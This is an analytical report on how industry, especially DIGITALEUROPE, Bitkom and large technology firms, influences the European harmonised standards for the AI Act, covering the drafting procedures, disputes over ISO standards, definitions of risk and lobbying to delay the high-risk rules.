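# Industry influence on the European standards for the AI Act

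## How the AI Act's harmonised standards are written

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. Most of its detailed obligations apply to high-risk AI systems, those used in areas the law regulates strictly, such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure. The Act states these obligations broadly and leaves the technical detail to European standards. A joint committee of two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards at the European Commission's request. Technology companies take part in the committee, and their trade associations, including Brussels-based DIGITALEUROPE, lobby the Commission over the standards' content and timing. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that researches and campaigns on corporate lobbying, alleged that large companies dominate the committee. The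 Commission disputes this.

How much a company can influence a standard depends on who drafts it, who votes on it and who can reject it.

### What the Act requires and what it leaves open

An AI system can count as high-risk if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, as recruitment and credit scoring are, or if it is a safety component in a product, such as a medical device, that EU product law already regulates. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), by Josep Soler Garrido and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, describes the requirements for such systems. The provider must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs, write technical documentation, inform users and make human oversight possible. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose, and pass a conformity assessment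 before it goes on the market. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The AI Act sets requirements too general for an engineer to build to. *Standardised bias* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) uses the rules on data as an example. The Act requires providers to examine their datasets for possible bias and to manage them using practices "appropriate" to the system's purpose. Standards bodies then have to work out what is appropriate.

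The EU has legislated for many products this way since 1985, under a policy called the New Approach. The law sets only "essential requirements", and standards give the technical details of how to meet them. The rationale is that a technology-neutral law does not need rewriting whenever the technology changes, and that specialists can revise a standard more easily than a parliament can revise a statute.

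A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to give technical detail to an EU law. Once the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. In its published answers on the AI standards, the Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, since an authority that doubts the system has to show that it does not comply. Under *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, if a standard covers only part of a requirement, the presumption applies only to that part.

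Following a harmonised standard is voluntary. A provider may use its own method instead, but it then has to persuade an authority, which may disagree, that the result satisfies the Act. Applying harmonised standards also lets some manufacturers avoid an outside inspection, because certain EU product laws allow them to assess their own products if the standards they applied cover all the relevant requirements. Under the 2026 amendments, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute for them, covering all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

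The wording of a standard therefore matters commercially. A company whose practice already matches it can comply cheaply, while a competitor with a different practice must change that practice or forgo the benefits of complying with the standard.

### From request to citation

The standard on AI risk management (draft number prEN 18228) illustrates the procedure. In May 2023, before the Act was final, the Commission adopted a standardisation request asking CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management. The deadline was April 2025, according to slides by the committee's secretariat, circulated as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). In 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one fitted to the final law and set a new deadline of August 2026.

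The Commission drafts the standardisation request, and representatives of the member states vote on it. CEN and CENELEC then decide whether to accept it. Companies have no vote, but the Act requires the Commission to consult stakeholders while preparing the request, and companies and their associations can then argue about what the standards should cover.

The members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, not companies. In June 2021 the two organisations set up a joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21. Its working groups draft the standards, and Working Group 2, on "operational aspects", is responsible for risk management.

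Individual experts write the text. They come from companies, universities, public authorities and civil society organisations, and they apply to join through a national standards body. The proportions from each are disputed. The group works by consensus, which in standardisation doesn't require unanimity, only that no important party keeps up its opposition on a point of substance. A company has its most direct influence during drafting, because its employee can propose a definition, object to someone else's, and be present when the group decides.

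The choice of convenor, who chairs the group, also matters. Small Business Standards holds that post in Working Group 2, as the European Commission pointed out in its reply to the European Ombudsman. The Ombudsman had opened an inquiry into the AI standards in September 2025 after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory. Small Business Standards is one of four "Annex III organisations", EU-funded bodies that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment in standard-setting but have no vote. The name refers to Annex III of the EU's 2012 standardisation regulation, not to Annex III of the AI Act.

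National delegations hold the votes in JTC 21. Each national standards body has a mirror committee, which follows JTC 21's work and agrees the position the country's delegation will vote for. Companies can sit on these committees alongside researchers, public authorities and consumer groups, so a firm without a vote in JTC 21 can still help decide how a country votes.

When the working group has finished its draft, CEN and CENELEC open it to enquiry. The national bodies make the draft public, collect comments from anyone interested and vote. The experts then work through the comments and revise the text. The enquiry gives a company outside the committee its chance to put an objection on the record. A company inside the committee can reopen a point that its expert lost during drafting, this time with the backing of a national body if the mirror committee agrees. The JTC 21 secretariat has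 asked the national bodies to make sure their comments are of high quality and reflect national consensus.

The national members, again the only voters, then hold a formal vote to accept or reject the text. It is too late for technical changes, so a company can influence the result only through its mirror committee's vote. (CEN and CENELEC have since allowed a shortened procedure for the delayed AI standards.) After ratification, the Commission checks the standard against the Act and the request. If the assessment is favourable, the Commission adopts a decision that cites the standard in the Official Journal. Nobody outside the Commission votes on this decision, but industry can lobby over it. DIGITALEUROPE, for example, has publicly called for timely citation of the standards under another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act.

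### What the Commission controls

The Commission follows the drafting through officials registered in JTC 21 as observers and counsellors. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it counted seven, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. They attend plenary and working group meetings, explain the law and comment on drafts, but they do not write the standards and have no vote.

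In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the existing drafts. They criticised the level of detail in the technical requirements, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The final review will use the same checklist. Its criteria include whether a standard leaves room for arbitrary choices, whether its tests are reproducible, and whether its requirements concern the product rather than the competence or resources of its maker.

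The Commission's main power is to refuse citation. CEN and CENELEC can still publish a standard that the Commission has refused to cite, and companies can still use it, but it gives them no presumption of conformity. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

By its own account, however, the European Commission may not interfere with the technical content if the procedure was lawful and the text matches the law. Officials can reject a clause that falls short of the Act, but the experts have to write the replacement. When two versions would both satisfy the Act, the experts choose between them. Influence over drafting matters most in that choice, which the Commission cannot veto.

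Article 41 provides a fallback if the standards fail. The Commission may adopt "common specifications", technical rules of its own that replace a harmonised standard. According to Springlex's *Article 41 Common specifications* (2024), an online copy of the provision, the Commission must first have requested a standard, and the request must have failed in some way. For instance, no standards organisation may have accepted it, the standard may be late, or it may deal inadequately with fundamental rights. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it was not planning to use this power because standardisation captures the state of the art and the consensus of industry and society. It was concerned about the delays but preferred to fill gaps with guidance, and it would reconsider common specifications only if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. The companies in JTC 21 were therefore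 unlikely to see the Commission take over the drafting.

### Two court rulings

Standards bodies are private and sell their standards. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice have made that arrangement harder to defend when a standard supports a law.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law, even though a private organisation wrote it. It also said that the Commission must monitor the standards organisations' work in detail and confirm that the final drafts comply before citing them. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards on toy safety. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because these standards have legal effects and people must have free access to the law.

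Corporate Europe Observatory bases its complaint to the Ombudsman on both judgments. It argues that if the standards are law, the Commission must ensure that their drafting is open too. It wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and release minutes and working documents. The Commission accepts that it has to monitor the process, but argues that a draft has no legal effect and is not part of EU law until it is cited. It therefore says that the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts or the related minutes, and adds that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

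This reading of the two judgments is plausible, because both concerned finished standards that the Commission had already cited. But it means the public gains its right to the text only after the text is settled. Before then, outsiders can see the draft only during the enquiry, and even then they aren't told who proposed which clause.

### Why fundamental rights are a new subject for standards

Product standards have dealt with risks to health and safety for decades. The AI Act also covers risks to fundamental rights, such as the right to non-discrimination. The Joint Research Centre describes this as new for AI standardisation. Existing international AI standards mostly help organisations protect their own objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to the people a system affects. Product safety standards are closer to the Act's approach, but they offer little guidance on rights.

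Soler Garrido and colleagues concede that a general standard may be unable to set accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. They ask instead for clear criteria that a provider must use to choose and justify its own. The provider would then decide, within criteria that JTC 21 wrote, how often a recruitment tool may wrongly reject a qualified applicant and whether those errors may fall more heavily on one group than on another.

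Davis and Schmidt argue that the standards bodies face a dilemma. The bodies can settle such questions themselves, for which they arguably lack the legitimacy, or they can seek consensus among parties whose interests diverge, which may be impossible while experts still disagree about how to measure bias. The resulting text could be too vague to guide anyone or too rigid for the variety of AI systems. Two technical documents on data and bias that JTC 21 had already approved, neither a full standard, avoid the contested question. Davis and Schmidt were writing in July 2025, before JTC 21 had sent mature drafts to enquiry, so their argument is about the difficulty of the task rather than the quality of the result. The Commission acknowledged part of the problem in a January 2025 draft of its new request, which instructed CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights and data protection.

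Article 40 of the AI Act sets several aims for standardisation, and both industry and its critics can quote it. Participants must promote investment, innovation and competitiveness, take account of international standards that are consistent with EU values and fundamental rights, and ensure a balanced representation of interests.

### DIGITALEUROPE and its members

DIGITALEUROPE dates from 1999, when two associations for information technology and telecommunications merged, and took its present name in 2009. It has 137 corporate members and 45 national trade associations, through which it represents more than 56,000 businesses.

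Several large AI firms belong to DIGITALEUROPE. Its slides for the 2026 board election, *Presentation Governance elections at DG Member Update Call* (2026), list Microsoft as having a continuing seat on the executive board. SAP and Siemens sit on the board announced in July (DIGITALEUROPE, 2026). Nvidia's training institute praises the company's membership in a testimonial for DIGITALEUROPE, and The Brussels Times' *Big tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels claims report* names Amazon as a member. Apple and Meta were on the association's membership list in September 2024. Google's representative left the board in June 2025 (DIGITALEUROPE, 2025), but the company could have remained a member.

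DIGITALEUROPE rejects the label "Big Tech". In a February 2026 reply to Corporate Europe Observatory, it described large technology companies as a small part of a membership that also covers manufacturing, healthcare and energy (DIGITALEUROPE, 2026). Each member has one vote, and all corporate members pay the same fee, about €55,000 a year based on the figures in DIGITALEUROPE's *Approval of budget 2026* (2025). These rules are good evidence against formal control by a few firms, but they are weaker evidence of whose staff have the time and expertise to prepare the association's positions.

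In a survey with 138 responses, reported in the same budget memorandum, DIGITALEUROPE's members ranked implementation of the AI Act second among their priorities for 2026, behind the EU's wider package to simplify digital rules. They placed AI standardisation in the next tier down. DIGITALEUROPE has no vote on a European standard, but it can influence the text through experts from its member companies, through the mirror committees that those companies can seek to join, and through the Commission.

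## Industry's case for following international standards

JTC 21 can write its own AI standards or adopt existing international ones. ISO and IEC, the global counterparts of CEN and CENELEC, publish the international standards and run a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42. DIGITALEUROPE wants Europe to adopt existing international standards in full. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, has made a similar case specifically for the AI Act.

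### One set of rules for a global product

A company that sells the same recruitment software in Europe, the United States and Japan can design, document and audit it once if all three markets accept one standard. If the EU has its own standard, the company needs a second set of procedures for Europe. A European start-up that wants to sell abroad has a similar problem, because the work it does for its home market may count for little elsewhere.

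DIGITALEUROPE's *Assessing merits and bottlenecks in Europe’s standardisation system* (2024), which covers digital products generally, argued that separate European standards merely add costs and barriers to foreign markets. The association blamed the Commission, whose detailed demands oblige experts to spend time modifying international standards before Europe can adopt them, which delays adoption. It also pointed out that the EU has signed trade agreements, including one at the World Trade Organization, that aim to align European and international standards.

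DIGITALEUROPE's *A European standardisation system fit for global influence* (2025) claims that existing international standards can meet most regulatory needs, even in a field as new as AI. It also calls for a fast route for adopting specifications from industry consortia, and for letting companies use parts of a standard for compliance before the rest is ready. The paper does not name an AI standard that would satisfy the Act or estimate the cost of diverging from international standards.

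Bitkom's *Status and challenges in the standardization of high-risk requirements* (2024) asked JTC 21 to give clear priority to adopting ISO's existing AI standards, which Bitkom expected to speed up the work considerably. Five months later, its *Wettbewerbsfähige AI-Act-Normen schaffen* (2025), or "Creating Competitive AI Act Standards", said that quality management should build on ISO 9001, the general standard, or on ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for an organisation's AI management system. It said risk management should build on ISO 31000, which applies to organisations of any kind, or on its AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 23894. Bitkom wanted technical requirements that companies could fit into the management systems they already run, rather than new definitions of quality and risk management specific to AI.

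The most persuasive part of industry's case is that a parallel system for AI would duplicate much of the work companies have already done, without necessarily making any product safer. According to the ISO survey that Bitkom cites, 1.25 million sites worldwide hold an ISO 9001 certificate, and these sites already have the procedures, trained staff and auditors. Companies outside the United States also have an interest in avoiding the duplication. Bitkom's members include nearly all the global players, but 82% of its member companies have their headquarters in Germany and 7% in the United States.

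Adopting international standards is also normal practice. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, the January 2025 investigation that alleged corporate dominance of JTC 21, cites a December 2023 report by CEN and CENELEC. According to that report, 35% of CEN's standards were adopted directly from ISO, and 81% of CENELEC's were adopted directly from IEC. The two bodies' cooperation agreements with ISO and IEC favour international work, provided it meets European legal and market requirements. The percentages cover standards of every kind, so they are not evidence that adoption would work for a law that protects fundamental rights.

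JTC 21 has used international standards for some of its work. ISO/IEC 23894, which only offers guidance, became a European standard in 2024 (DIN Media's *Information technology* (2025)). ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on logging, is a joint project led by SC 42. The European Trade Union Confederation, which follows JTC 21's work as an Annex III organisation, expected the logging standard to support at least part of the Act's record-keeping rules if the Commission approved it (ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026)). The Commission doesn't object to international standards in principle. Its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) says that some might suit the Act, partly because European experts had helped to write them with EU law in mind.

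### Who writes the international standards

Critics of this approach point to who drafts the international standards. Corporate Europe Observatory found that a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42 and that employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. In its own progress chart, JTC 21 rated more than a third of the standards it was developing as highly or very highly similar to ISO/IEC texts. Seven of the ISO/IEC standards had a named editor, and six of those editors worked for companies, including two for Microsoft and one for IBM. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that US multinationals had set the framework for Europe's standards before JTC 21 began.

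The concern is reasonable because a first draft shapes what follows. But the figures show who employs the editors and which texts are similar, not whether a company inserted a clause for its own benefit. Editors also have to persuade the other experts, and the cooperation agreements are meant to produce some similarity.

A firmer objection concerns access. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that Annex III organisations have no automatic right to take part at ISO/IEC level and would need twice the resources to do so. The more JTC 21 relies on SC 42, the more drafting happens where Europe's consumer and worker representatives may be absent. The claim that SC 42 consists almost entirely of large technology companies has weaker support, because it comes from unnamed sources and Corporate Europe Observatory's figures on who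 takes part in ISO date from a 2004 study.

International standards also tend to contain recommendations where the AI Act needs requirements. Only requirements can help to give a presumption of conformity. An anonymous expert who sat on both committees blamed this tendency on lobbying by technology companies. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, said that global players want European standards to be as close as possible to international ones, and that many stakeholders prefer best practice to enforceable requirements.

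### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

Article 17 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a quality management system. ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation should govern its AI work, looked like a ready-made way to meet this requirement. It came out in December 2023, a few months before the Act became law.

The same anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that "Big Tech" and the United States had pushed hard for JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001, but did not name any company. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard at SC 42 and was JTC 21's editor for the item. This put Microsoft in a good position to promote the standard, but does not prove that Microsoft led the push. Bitkom's May 2025 paper publicly recommended building on the standard a year after the Commission's AI Office had indicated that it did not fully match the Act, according to Adam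 Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter post about the European alternative.

The Commission eventually ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it gave two reasons: the standard and the Act understand risk differently, and their management systems have different objectives. Hallensleben raised the related problem that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, while the Act deals with products. His point is not decisive on its own, because any quality management system is a set of organisational processes. The standard's suitability depends on the purpose of those processes. Article 17 requires them to ensure that each high-risk system complies with the law, whereas a company can run an orderly management system to pursue its own goals.

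After a dispute that delayed the work by more than a year, JTC 21 agreed to go through the international text line by line, keep what fitted and write the rest itself. The result was a separate European standard, prEN 18286. As Smith explains, "quality" in this standard means compliance with the Act. It covers matters such as design controls, testing, data management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents to authorities. It could not let providers pick their own controls from a list, as ISO/IEC 42001 does, because a harmonised standard may not leave that choice to them. The draft made some allowance for companies that had already invested in the international standards by including annexes that map its structure to ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 9001.

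prEN 18286 failed its first enquiry, which closed in January 2026. ETUC reported that it fell short both on the number of countries in favour and on the count weighted by population, and that it drew 1,288 comments. The result does not reveal whether the opponents wanted a text closer to ISO/IEC 42001 or further from it. JTC 21 revised the draft, and on 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that it had cited the finished standard, EN 18286:2026, in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

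A separate enquiry on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as an ordinary European standard ran until February 2026. CEN and CENELEC did not intend it to become a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so it gives no presumption of conformity.

### Two meanings of risk

ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The objectives are those of the organisation doing the assessment, and the effect can be good or bad, so a chance of higher profit counts as well as a chance of loss. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The relevant harm is to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

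The two can lead to different conclusions, as in this example with invented figures. A hiring tool screens 10,000 qualified applicants a year, 2,000 of them over 50. It wrongly rejects 2% of the younger applicants (160 people) and 10% of the older ones (200 people). Correcting the problem would cost the company €400,000 a year. If the company does nothing, it expects to lose €80,000 a year in legal claims and departing customers.

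If the company's objective is profit, an assessment under ISO 31000 favours leaving the tool alone, since correcting it would cost €400,000 and prevent a loss of only €80,000. An assessment under the Act starts with the applicants. A qualified applicant over 50 has a one in ten chance of wrongly losing a job opportunity, five times the chance a younger applicant faces. This estimate excludes the company's costs and losses. If the company has set a limit under which no age group's error rate may be more than double another's, the tool fails, and the company has to correct it or keep it off the market.

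The example omits that a company using ISO 31000 may include equal treatment among its objectives, and could then reach the same answer as under the Act. But ISO 31000 leaves that choice to the company. The anonymous expert warned that the ISO definition would therefore have let companies weigh human rights against profit. The Commission drew the same distinction in its January 2025 response, describing ISO's concept as organisational risk.

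ISO has more than one definition of risk, however. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises committees on writing safety standards, and ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices, both define risk by the probability and severity of harm, as the Act does. Bitkom's list of standards to build on includes ISO 31000 as well as risk management standards for medical devices and machinery. "Alignment with ISO" could therefore mean adopting either the definition that the Commission rejected or the one the Act already uses.

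### What the draft on AI risk management contains

JTC 21 chose the harm-based definition for prEN 18228. According to its introduction, the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), bases its approach on established product safety principles. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout an AI system's life, and expressly excludes the management of risks that organisations themselves face. ISO 31000 appears in an annex that sets no requirements. But the draft does borrow from other ISO texts. For example, it takes its definition of a risk management file from ISO 14971.

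The provider of the hiring tool would begin by defining what the tool is for and how employers might foreseeably misuse it, for example by letting it reject applicants without review. It would then identify the hazards, estimate the probability and severity of each harm, and compare the results with its own criteria for acceptable risk. Where a risk was too high, the provider would add controls in the standard's order of preference. It would then assess the remaining risks individually and as a whole. Once the tool was on sale, the provider would have to keep collecting information and act on it.

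Work on the standard began in April 2024, according to DIN's project page, *AI Risk Management* (2026). The working group finished the draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the enquiry, with a revised scope still awaiting approval. The enquiry opened on 7 May 2026. A listing by the retailer iTeh Standards, *AI Risk Management*, forecasts publication in March 2027.

National comment periods differed. The Swedish standards body, SIS (2026), took comments until 1 July, while Germany's DIN took comments on a German-English edition from 11 September to 11 November. The German comment period was probably not a second European enquiry. The contents list in DIN's *Risikomanagement für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) has the same reference number and main clauses as the May draft, and DIN had also taken comments on a bilingual edition of prEN 18286 after the European enquiry on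 that draft closed.

Objections raised at enquiry may not change the first published version of a standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, under the shortened procedure for AI standards, a draft that passes its enquiry can go straight to publication. JTC 21 then deals with the comments in the next version. If CEN and CENELEC use this procedure for prEN 18228, companies and consumer groups that dislike a clause will have to wait for the next version for any change to it.

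### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

prEN 18228 requires each provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". In the example of the hiring tool, the company chose the limit of double the error rate. Had it chosen six times, the same tool would have passed, provided the company could justify the limit.

The main beneficiaries are providers, who keep control of the threshold. Large companies probably gain most, because they have lawyers and data scientists who can write criteria and defend them to an authority. Small firms can also set their own threshold, but they have no number to copy. Rejected applicants are harmed if a provider sets a lax threshold, and their protection may depend on which company's software the employer bought.

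There is still a good case for the rule, since no single limit would suit every high-risk use. Bitkom argued in December 2024 that tolerance for faults naturally differs between medicine, cars and information technology. Galisai (2026), a white paper from Sapienza University of Rome, proposes that general standards prescribe the process and the evidence, while sector-specific profiles set the thresholds. That would answer much of the criticism, but only in sectors where someone writes a profile, because elsewhere the provider's own limit would still be the only one.

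The rule also has a precedent outside the technology industry. ISO 14971 has long required medical device makers to set their own criteria without specifying acceptable risk levels, and prEN 18228 uses almost the same sentence. The wording by itself is therefore poor evidence that AI companies obtained a concession, especially as a small-business body convenes the working group. The papers in which DIGITALEUROPE and Bitkom argued for international standards all predate the draft, so they do not show what either association thinks of it.

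The medical precedent has limits, though. Device makers can often use clinical evidence to decide whether a benefit justifies a physical risk, but no comparable evidence exists on how much discrimination a hiring tool should be allowed to cause. JTC 21 declines to set an acceptable level, which leaves this political decision to companies with a financial interest in it.

The draft does require that company to use objective criteria, take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, and keep its reasoning on file. Annexes discuss how to gather evidence for the criteria and how to assess an interference with fundamental rights, but they are informative, so a provider can comply without following them. An authority could easily check whether a provider had met its own limit, but it would be harder to prove that the limit was too generous. Hallensleben acknowledged that standards focused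 on process tend to make outcomes harder to enforce.

Before it cites the standard, the Commission will have to decide whether the providers' criteria are objective enough, because its checklist covers whether a text leaves room for arbitrary choices. If it accepts the criteria, a company that follows the standard will have a presumption of conformity while applying a limit it chose for itself.

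## Industry's calls for more time

In April 2025, CEN and CENELEC said that work on the AI standards due that August would extend into 2026, Euronews (2025) reported. The high-risk rules were still due to apply to hiring and the other listed uses from August 2026, so companies faced legal duties before the standards were ready. Over the following year, trade associations, large companies and small firms asked the EU to postpone the rules for different lengths of time and not always for the same reason.

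### Who asked for what

In May 2025 Bitkom requested another 24 months. Its *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards* also called for fewer standardisation projects, so experts could concentrate on those the Act requires.

On 4 June, DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package* (2025) proposed that each requirement automatically take effect 12 months after the relevant standard is published. DIGITALEUROPE also wanted the EU to delete the Commission's power to adopt common specifications, arguing that the mere possibility of them discourages companies from investing in standards. Together, the two changes would have let JTC 21, where DIGITALEUROPE's members have experts, determine when the requirements took effect. If the committee never finished a standard, the corresponding requirement would never apply, and the Commission could not adopt common specifications instead.

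CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, called for a halt to the Act's implementation until "all the missing elements are in place", according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, CCIA Europe calls for temporary suspension of implementation of regulation*. On 3 July, nearly 50 chief executives of major European companies published an open letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop". The pause was meant to allow reasonable implementation and further simplification of the rules, according to the letter as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The executives wanted it to cover general-purpose AI models too, such as those behind chatbots. The Commission refused a general grace period at that stage (Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*).

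Small firms also wanted a delay. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Help Europe Lead in AI*, an undated joint letter written before the rules were due to apply, asked for postponement until August 2027 at the earliest. It also asked for enforcement to start at least six months after the standards, guidance and regulatory test environments were available. The European AI Forum, which represents AI start-ups and smaller companies, called postponement a long-standing demand of many European start-ups.

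In November 2025 the Commission changed course and proposed a delay. The rules would apply to the listed uses from December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from August 2028. The Commission could bring these dates forward once it judged that standards and other support were available. DIGITALEUROPE (2025) welcomed the proposal the same day, saying the extra time "will allow us to finalise the required technical standards".

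Three months later it objected to the early trigger because companies could not plan around a date that depended on the Commission's assessment. In *AI omnibus* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE asked for firm dates in a separate, fast-tracked law, which would leave more time to negotiate other changes to the Act. BDI, the main German industry federation, also wanted a fixed date. In March 2026, almost 50 digital industry organisations backed a separate law (O'Shea, 2026, *Industry calls on European Parliament to intervene on AI Act*).

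Meta's German subsidiary sent a two-page paper, *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, to Germany's digital ministry on 26 March 2026, according to the German parliament's lobby register (Lobbyregister's *Vereinfachung der Digitalgesetzgebung* (2025)). The paper proposed pausing the full AI framework until at least August 2028.

| Request | When the rules would apply to a hiring tool | Delay for general-purpose models? |
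|---|---|---|
| Bitkom, May 2025 | August 2028 | No |
| DIGITALEUROPE, June 2025 | 12 months after each standard | No |
| Chief executives' letter, July 2025 | August 2028 | Yes |
| European DIGITAL SME Alliance, undated | August 2027, or six months after standards and other support are ready, if later | No |
| DIGITALEUROPE, February 2026 | December 2027 | No |
| Meta, March 2026 | August 2028 at the earliest | Yes |

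Missing standards justify only some of these requests. The Commission has never requested standards for general-purpose models, so JTC 21's delays don't justify postponing the rules on them. Meta gave a different reason, saying it wanted time for a "competitiveness-driven review" of the law.

### Whether companies can comply without standards

Industry's best argument is that companies cannot prepare for standards that do not exist. A provider decides early in development which data to collect, what to log and how to test, and changing those decisions later can mean rebuilding the system. A provider that devises its own method in 2026 may find in 2027 that the standard requires different tests and records, and have to pay for the work twice. DIGITALEUROPE estimates that companies typically need at least 12 months after a standard is cited to work it into their products and procedures.

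Complying without a standard also posed practical problems. A provider using its own method has to be able to persuade an authority that it complies, but only eight of the 27 member states had designated their market surveillance authorities, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance. Some manufacturers would need an outside inspection, and DIGITALEUROPE cited an estimate that only about 20 of the 44 bodies that inspect medical devices planned to seek designation under the AI Act. There was a precedent in radio equipment, where, according to Smith, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive outside assessment until the EU harmonised the cybersecurity standards in 2025.

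The uncertainty is worse for small firms. The alliance's letter says they must either guess at how to comply, and risk expensive failure, or freeze innovation. It also says large technology companies can cope with the uncertainty because they have compliance teams and legal budgets. If so, the argument for a delay is stronger for small firms than for Meta.

The main reply is that the legal duties do not depend on the standards, which are voluntary. DIGITALEUROPE conceded in a footnote to its June 2025 paper that companies can show compliance in other ways, though possibly at greater cost. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026), a press release from February, made the stronger claim that businesses "cannot comply without the missing pieces". This is fair for a manufacturer that cannot find the inspection body it needs, but exaggerated for a provider that can assess its own system.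 In November 2025 the law firm CMS advised clients to start on data governance, risk management, documentation and bias testing, so that any later adjustments to the standards would be incremental (CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025)).

Delay also harms the people whom the systems affect. Privacy and consumer groups responded to the July 2025 letter by warning against dismantling legal protections (Newswav's *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act*). In the earlier invented example, the hiring tool wrongly rejects 200 qualified older applicants a year, but would reject only 40 if it were as accurate for them as for younger ones. If the Act would have forced a correction in August 2026, a delay to December 2027 means about 210 more wrongful rejections. Anti-discrimination law still applies during the delay, but rejected applicants have to discover what happened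 and bring a claim.

Some of those applicants may wait much longer. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling the same model. A company could launch a hiring tool for private employers in November 2027 and go on selling it without meeting the new requirements. Frequent software changes limit the exemption, but a later start date still lets more systems qualify.

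### Why the standards are late

The Commission's original timetable, which allowed 23 months from May 2023 to April 2025, was probably unrealistic. In July 2024 DIGITALEUROPE said that a standard usually takes three years to prepare and adopt. Three years from the Commission's request would have been May 2026. Three years from July 2024, when the EU published the final Act and the experts had a settled text, would be July 2027. The first harmonised standard arrived in October 2026 and the one on risk management is forecast for March 2027, so both fall within that range.

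The task was also large and new. In slides for the member states, JTC 21's secretariat blamed the delay on technical complexity, the need for consensus and the many experts who had never drafted a standard (Council of the EU). ETUC reported that Commission officials told the committee's November 2025 plenary the delay was largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. The experts on risk management were then working through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of their draft, while the group on datasets still needed more contributions. The secretariat and the Commission have an interest in playing down their mistakes, but DIGITALEUROPE's February 2026 paper also blamed novelty and complexity.

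That paper is hard to reconcile with two of DIGITALEUROPE's other positions. In 2024, the association had blamed delays across EU standardisation on the checks that the Commission introduced after the *James Elliott* ruling. The complaint is documented, but it mainly concerns citation, and the AI standards were late long before any of them reached that stage. The checks did cause some rework on AI. In late 2025, for example, the Commission's review of the cybersecurity draft led to a comprehensive redraft. DIGITALEUROPE also argued in its June 2025 paper that more time was needed because existing international standards "cannot simply be reused or slightly adapted" for the AI Act. Elsewhere that year, it said that such standards could meet most regulatory needs, even in AI.

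By Corporate Europe Observatory's own estimate, the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed work by more than a year. The Commission's rejection of that standard confirms that there was a disagreement, but the dispute cannot easily explain the overall delay, because the quality management standard was the first to be finished. The dispute may have occupied experts whom the risk management project needed, since the same working group handles both, but there is no published evidence of this.

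Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suggested that large technology companies stalled on purpose to keep the work at international level. The interviewees are unnamed, and the published account identifies no company, meeting or document, so deliberate delay is possible but unproven. Delay could have benefited these companies, particularly once industry began asking for the law to wait for the standards. But stalling before November 2025 was risky, because the rules were still due to apply in August 2026 and a company might have had to comply without a presumption of conformity.

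### The attempt to speed up the work

On 30 September 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee the standards programme, postponed new JTC 21 projects unrelated to the Commission's request. Bitkom had asked for something similar in a paper in May, but there is no evidence that the paper prompted the decision.

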